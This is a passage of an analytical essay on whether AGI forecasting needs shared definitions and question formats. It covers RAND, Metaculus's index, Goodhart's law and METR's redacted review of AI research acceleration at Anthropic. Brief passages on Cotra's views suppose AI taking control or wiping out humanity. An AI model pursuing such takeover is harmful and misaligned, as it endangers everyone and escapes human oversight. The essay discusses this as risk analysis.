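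The RAND team doesn't draft any questions. A standard question would have to specify at least the event, the form of the answer, the assumed conditions and the evidence that would decide the outcome. One example could be "Assuming no deliberate slowdown, what is the probability that by the end of 2030 most members of a named panel will agree that a system on sale meets this definition?"

The RAND team also suggests a "crosswalk", a table that matches definitions of AGI to milestones people could observe, but leaves it for future work. The team's own table of indicators links training costs, productivity statistics and similar measures to the disputes they bear on, such as how fast AI will spread, and not to definitions. A few rows of a crosswalk might look like this:

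| Definition | A milestone that would count towards it | Who could observe it |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI as Grace and colleagues define it | Machines wire houses better and more cheaply than electricians | Anyone who needs a house wired |
| TED-AI | AI beats top experts in blind comparisons across many remote jobs | Independent testers, if the developer gives them access |
| "Full automation" of AI research, in Cotra's sense | Research slows by less than a quarter while the human researchers take a month off | The company |
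| Karnofsky's transition in society | The economy grows several times faster than it does today | Statistical agencies, perhaps years later |

No single milestone here would settle whether AI had met the definition. HLMI, for instance, covers every task, and wiring houses is only one. But forecasters who use different definitions could still compare when they expect each milestone to be reached.

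### A climate-style report

The blogger Trevor Klee wanted AGI forecasters to copy the IPCC. He complained that they write long essays defending their own theories and have so few facts in common that they can't agree on which ones are missing. He proposed a new organisation that would collect data, build consensus models and describe AI's current and future effects. It would state every assumption, so that a reader who accepted them all would reach the same date for AGI.

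Klee thought 15 writers, paid $75,000 each for a total of $1.125 million, could produce a first report in six months. The FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund linked to a cryptocurrency exchange, had just offered $1.5 million in a competition for AGI predictions.

Klee also wanted forecasters to replace exact probabilities with defined terms such as "likely", because "60 per cent by 2043" looks as precise as a weather forecast. But in the experiments on the IPCC's wording, readers misjudged such terms even with the definitions in front of them. A numerical range, such as 40 to 80 per cent, would show the imprecision without relying on terms that readers misjudge.

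The reader who replied that the IPCC had a better-defined question also argued that the vaguer question about AGI makes common standards "even more necessary". If that is right, Klee's organisation would have to agree on definitions before building a consensus model, because the modellers would need to know what they were predicting.

### A yearly test and an index

Metaculus considered testing the most general AI systems once a year and asking forecasters to predict the results. It would publish a score for generality, detailed enough to rank even weak systems. The organisers would change the tasks every year and keep them secret beforehand, so that developers couldn't build the answers into their systems. Forecasters would learn within a year how well they had done.

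A drawback of the secrecy is that when scores rise from one year to the next, it is unclear whether the AI has improved or the new tasks are easier. The organisers could find out by also running some of the previous year's systems on the new tasks, as METR did when it revised its own task set.

Metaculus said it was "strongly considering" the event. After a critic objected, it replied that it shouldn't go ahead without first considering the consequences carefully and consulting disinterested parties. Metaculus also runs the AI Forecasting Benchmark, a separate project that compares AI systems' forecasts with people's.

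Metaculus did launch another idea, the index, which gives a vague question a numerical answer between −100 and 100. Metaculus explains that the index's author chooses a set of smaller questions, gives each one a weight and decides whether a "yes" should push the index up or down. One way to calculate such a score is

index = 100 × Σ wᵢ × (2pᵢ − 1) / Σ wᵢ,

where pᵢ is the forecast probability of the favourable answer to question i and wᵢ is the question's weight.

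The first index covers readiness for AGI. At a workshop, Metaculus asked participants to assume that AGI arrives in 2030 and to name three things they would ask an oracle about the world just before then. They narrowed the questions to eight, and each participant divided ten points among those eight. Two questions tied for first, one about laws that would require outside audits, transparency and compliance with companies' own safety policies, and the other about a public list of AI safety incidents.

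Suppose forecasters give the laws a 40 per cent chance and the list an 80 per cent chance. An index of these two questions is 0 if the laws have three times the weight of the list, and 20 if the weights are equal. Metaculus accepts that authors may choose weights by feel, and hopes that people will argue about the weights.

An index of progress towards AGI would work in the same way. Forecasters could settle every small question without agreeing on what AGI is, but choosing the questions and their weights would amount to defining AGI. The workshop prompt also didn't define the AGI that arrives in 2030, so participants may have been preparing for different events.

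### Official and industry standards

Governments and companies are working on technical standards for AI safety and testing, not for forecasting. In a written answer on 3 December 2026, published in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), the Foreign Office minister Chris Elmore said the UK's AI Security Institute would publish details of new international technical standards before the G20 meeting in Miami. The answer does not mention AGI or forecasts of it.

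The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has classified the tests that companies run before releasing a model. Its categories include benchmarks, attempts to break a model's safeguards, and studies of how much a model helps people carry out dangerous tasks. Shared names for tests make results easier to compare, but they don't define what result would count as AGI.

### The argument for a standard

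The case for a shared standard depends on four claims:

1. Much of the disagreement between AGI forecasts comes from differences in definition.
2. If forecasters shared a target, the rest of their disagreement would become visible.
3. Evidence could then show who was right.
4. The benefits would be greater than the costs.

Different definitions explain some disputes, such as whether Astra is AGI, but the 2023 survey suggests that they leave much of the disagreement unexplained. For questions about twenty years ahead, the median answer about every task differed from the median answer about every occupation by 28 percentage points, while the middle 70 per cent of answers about every task spanned 71 points. Asking everyone the same question would have removed the 28-point gap but left most of the variation.

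Different definitions don't fully explain even that gap, since full automation should come no later than HLMI. Changing only the answer format also moved the forecast HLMI date by 17 years. The survey therefore supports RAND's call for standard question formats better than it supports a standard definition alone.

A shared target makes the remaining disagreement visible only if people with opposite expectations have to give different answers. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra uses this as an argument for forecasting a self-sufficient AI population, which could maintain and copy itself if every human died. Cotra thinks such a population will more likely than not exist within ten years, and expects many people who say AGI has already arrived to find that "absolutely crazy". Yet both Cotra and those people could answer "yes" if asked whether there will be AGI by 2036.

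People can still disagree after they identify exactly what they disagree about. Sarma and colleagues describe a tournament in which superforecasters and specialists discussed existential risks for months and still disagreed substantially about AI. In a 2025 survey, a quarter of experts put the chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040 at 81 per cent or more, and another quarter put it at 30 per cent or less. These mathematical problems are precisely stated, so their definition can't explain the gap, though respondents may have differed over how much human help was allowed.

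Short-term questions provide evidence about who is right. From 2021 to 2023, the researcher Jacob Steinhardt compared forecasts of benchmark scores with the results. Machine-learning researchers and superforecasters both underestimated progress on MATH, a mathematics benchmark. By the second year the researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

How much such a test reveals about AGI depends on how differently the two sides answer. Suppose you think a "fast" and a "slow" view of AI progress are equally likely to be right. The fast view gives a milestone an 80 per cent chance of happening within a year, and the slow view gives it 40 per cent. If it happens, the odds in favour of the fast view become

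0.80 / 0.40 = 2 to 1.

Five such milestones would bring the odds to 32 to 1, provided that the outcomes are independent under each view. If one view gives each milestone a 70 per cent chance and the other gives it 65 per cent, five successes would bring the odds only to about 1.4 to 1. Many popular benchmark questions may be like this, because forecasters can expect the same scores and still disagree about what they mean. Organisers of a tournament meant to settle disputes about AGI should therefore ask each side beforehand what it expects, and keep the questions on which the two sides differ.

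The benefits are harder to establish. In RAND's 2024 wargames, participants recommended very different policies depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had, so a shared definition might at least keep officials from misunderstanding one another. But better measurements don't necessarily lead to action. Sarma and colleagues point out that AI has passed professional exams and saturated difficult benchmarks without any single milestone changing policy dramatically. They therefore warn against treating indicators as trip wires, although their summary recommends "explicit triggers" for reassessing plans, such as AI automating more than half of AI research.

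The financial cost would be small if Klee's estimate is anywhere near right. RAND's team argues that building forecasting infrastructure nobody ends up needing would be a far smaller loss than neglecting it. It also concedes that if AGI arrives very soon, most of its research agenda won't be ready in time to matter. That is a reason to start with work that takes weeks, such as agreeing on question wording, rather than years. Most of the objections concern the non-financial drawbacks, which are more serious.

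### Would developers aim at the standard?

A measure often becomes less useful once people have a reason to raise it, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. The RAND review gives the example of MMLU, the multiple-choice test in one of the Metaculus AGI questions. The best score rose from about 43 per cent in 2020 to 86.4 per cent in 2023, when GPT-4 came close to human experts. But when researchers hid one of the wrong options, GPT-4 supplied the missing text 57 per cent of the time, which suggests it may have seen the questions in training.

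Keeping tasks secret and changing them often reduces this problem. Sarma and colleagues don't expect any single test to last. They want organisations outside the AI companies to maintain a collection of tests that stop being useful at different rates.

The objection also applies much more to tests than to definitions. If the standard requires AI to do all of an accountant's work for less than an accountant's pay, a developer trying to meet it has to build a system that does that work. But a company could meet the cost condition by selling the service at a loss for a few months. The criteria would therefore have to use the cost of running the system instead of its price.

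### Would it fix the wrong measure?

Sarma and colleagues suggest that AGI forecasting may be "pre-paradigmatic", the historian Thomas Kuhn's term for a field whose researchers don't yet agree on what counts as evidence or which questions to ask. A standard adopted too early could lead forecasters to focus on the wrong quantity. A committee that had chosen MMLU in 2020 would have needed a new measure three years later.

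Klee's history of the IPCC partly answers this objection. In its first report, in 1990, the panel acknowledged that the warming so far was no larger than natural variation could produce. Scientists could already organise their data and list what they didn't know, and the field developed from there. But they had also agreed to measure temperature, and AGI forecasters have no equivalent measure.

A standard for reporting forecasts carries much less of this risk than a standard measure of intelligence. Forecasters could agree on a format for stating their definitions, conditions and evidence while still using several definitions. Version numbers would let them replace a definition without confusing old forecasts with new ones.

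### Would it speed up AI?

The critic of the Metaculus event feared that a well-publicised score would make developers compete to raise it and so develop dangerous capabilities sooner. At least three other people at or associated with the research organisation Rethink Priorities shared the worry, all with low confidence. Metaculus called the concern "valid" and suggested that forecasting could help estimate the effect.

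Developers already compete on public tests such as ARC-AGI-3, so one more yearly event would probably add less pressure now than when few such tests existed. It would also give forecasters less new information. The objection is weak against standard question wording, because companies can't compete for a higher score on it.

### Who would write it?

A company could gain from a definition of AGI that is easy to meet if reaching AGI attracts investors, or from one that is hard to meet if reaching AGI brings regulation. For years, OpenAI and Microsoft had opposite interests in how AGI was defined. Governments also have reasons to want AGI to seem close or far away.

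Even the funding of a test can make its results harder to trust. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote problems for it didn't learn this until the day OpenAI announced o3's score. This doesn't show that OpenAI misused the access, but outsiders had to rely on the company's word that it hadn't.

Sarma and colleagues want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, and spread across universities, governments and civil society. This would address direct payments but do less about shared assumptions, since forecasters and AI researchers often move in the same social circles, as the RAND team also notes. Publishing the reasons for each choice, along with any dissent, would at least let outsiders see where shared assumptions influenced those choices.

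### Forecasting something narrower

Some people would rather drop "AGI" than standardise it. Cotra tries to avoid the term because it "practically begs to be watered down", and prefers to forecast events that matter for a particular decision. For example, a self-sufficient AI population matters to someone who worries that AI could kill everyone, because AI systems that wiped out humanity before they could run their own power stations and chip factories would soon shut down too.

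It may still be hard to tell when the milestone has been reached. Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which AI does most of the research, many robots are working, and nobody knows whether the few remaining human workers are essential. No one can safely settle the question by removing them. Cotra also warns that AI could take control while it still depends on people for physical work, so a government shouldn't wait for AI to become self-sufficient before acting.

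Automated AI research should come earlier and bears more directly on how fast AI will improve. But a threshold such as "more than half of AI research" has to specify how research is measured. AI might write 90 per cent of a company's code, run 60 per cent of its experiments and choose 10 per cent of its research directions, so the company would be above or below the threshold depending on which share it reported.

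The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compares AGI to a destination whose boundary matters only as you get close. Someone driving from Edinburgh to London can travel for hours without knowing where London officially begins. On this view, a vague idea of AGI was good enough while AGI seemed decades away.

The comparison justified vague definitions better in the past than it does now. OpenAI's president already says that we have reached AGI, and Cotra expects the main stages of research automation to be only a few years apart. For people with short forecasts, the time between meeting one definition of AGI and meeting another can be longer than the time left until the first is met.

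Forecasting narrower events instead of AGI changes what a standard should cover, but forecasters still need one. Forecasters of research automation, for example, have to agree on wording, conditions and evidence as much as forecasters of AGI do, and a few companies hold most of the evidence they need.

### Evidence that outsiders can't see

Sarma and colleagues at RAND want AI companies to track how much of their research AI has automated. Useful figures would include the number and length of experiments that AI agents run, the agents' error rates and the share of code they write. Companies could keep the data private for now, but in standard formats, so they could later share the data or summaries of it with regulators and trusted evaluators. Sarma and colleagues recognise that no company wants to go first.

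Anthropic took a step towards this in 2026 by giving METR access to training metrics, test scores for unreleased models, internal forecasts and staff. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with research probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at released models could see a single jump and otherwise steady progress. Adding recent internal models made the trend look like a continuing acceleration and raised one estimate of the speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times. METR's range, roughly 1.3 to 3 times, was much wider than that difference.

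Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". This resembles the objection to the Metaculus event, but it is more persuasive here because details of a working research method would help a competitor far more than a test score would.

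METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted evidence. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. But they can't check how METR interpreted the redacted evidence, and METR says much of it could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

Written thresholds haven't prevented disputes either. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

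Standard formats would help with some of this. In May, METR (2026) found that a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its sample size, its framing and how finely it divided the possible answers. If every company asked its staff the same well-tested questions, forecasters could at least compare the answers over time and between companies. METR's earlier research suggests that staff would still struggle to judge their own speed-up accurately.

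A common format can't make a company release its data. When a House of Commons committee asked for the full METR report, Anthropic refused. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, accepted in a letter of 4 December that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" (*METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, 2026). The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that commercial sensitivity is a reason not to publish the material but doesn't rule out showing it to Parliament (Byrne, 2026). If Anthropic agrees, the committee will be able to check METR's reasoning, but forecasters outside Parliament will still have only the redacted version.
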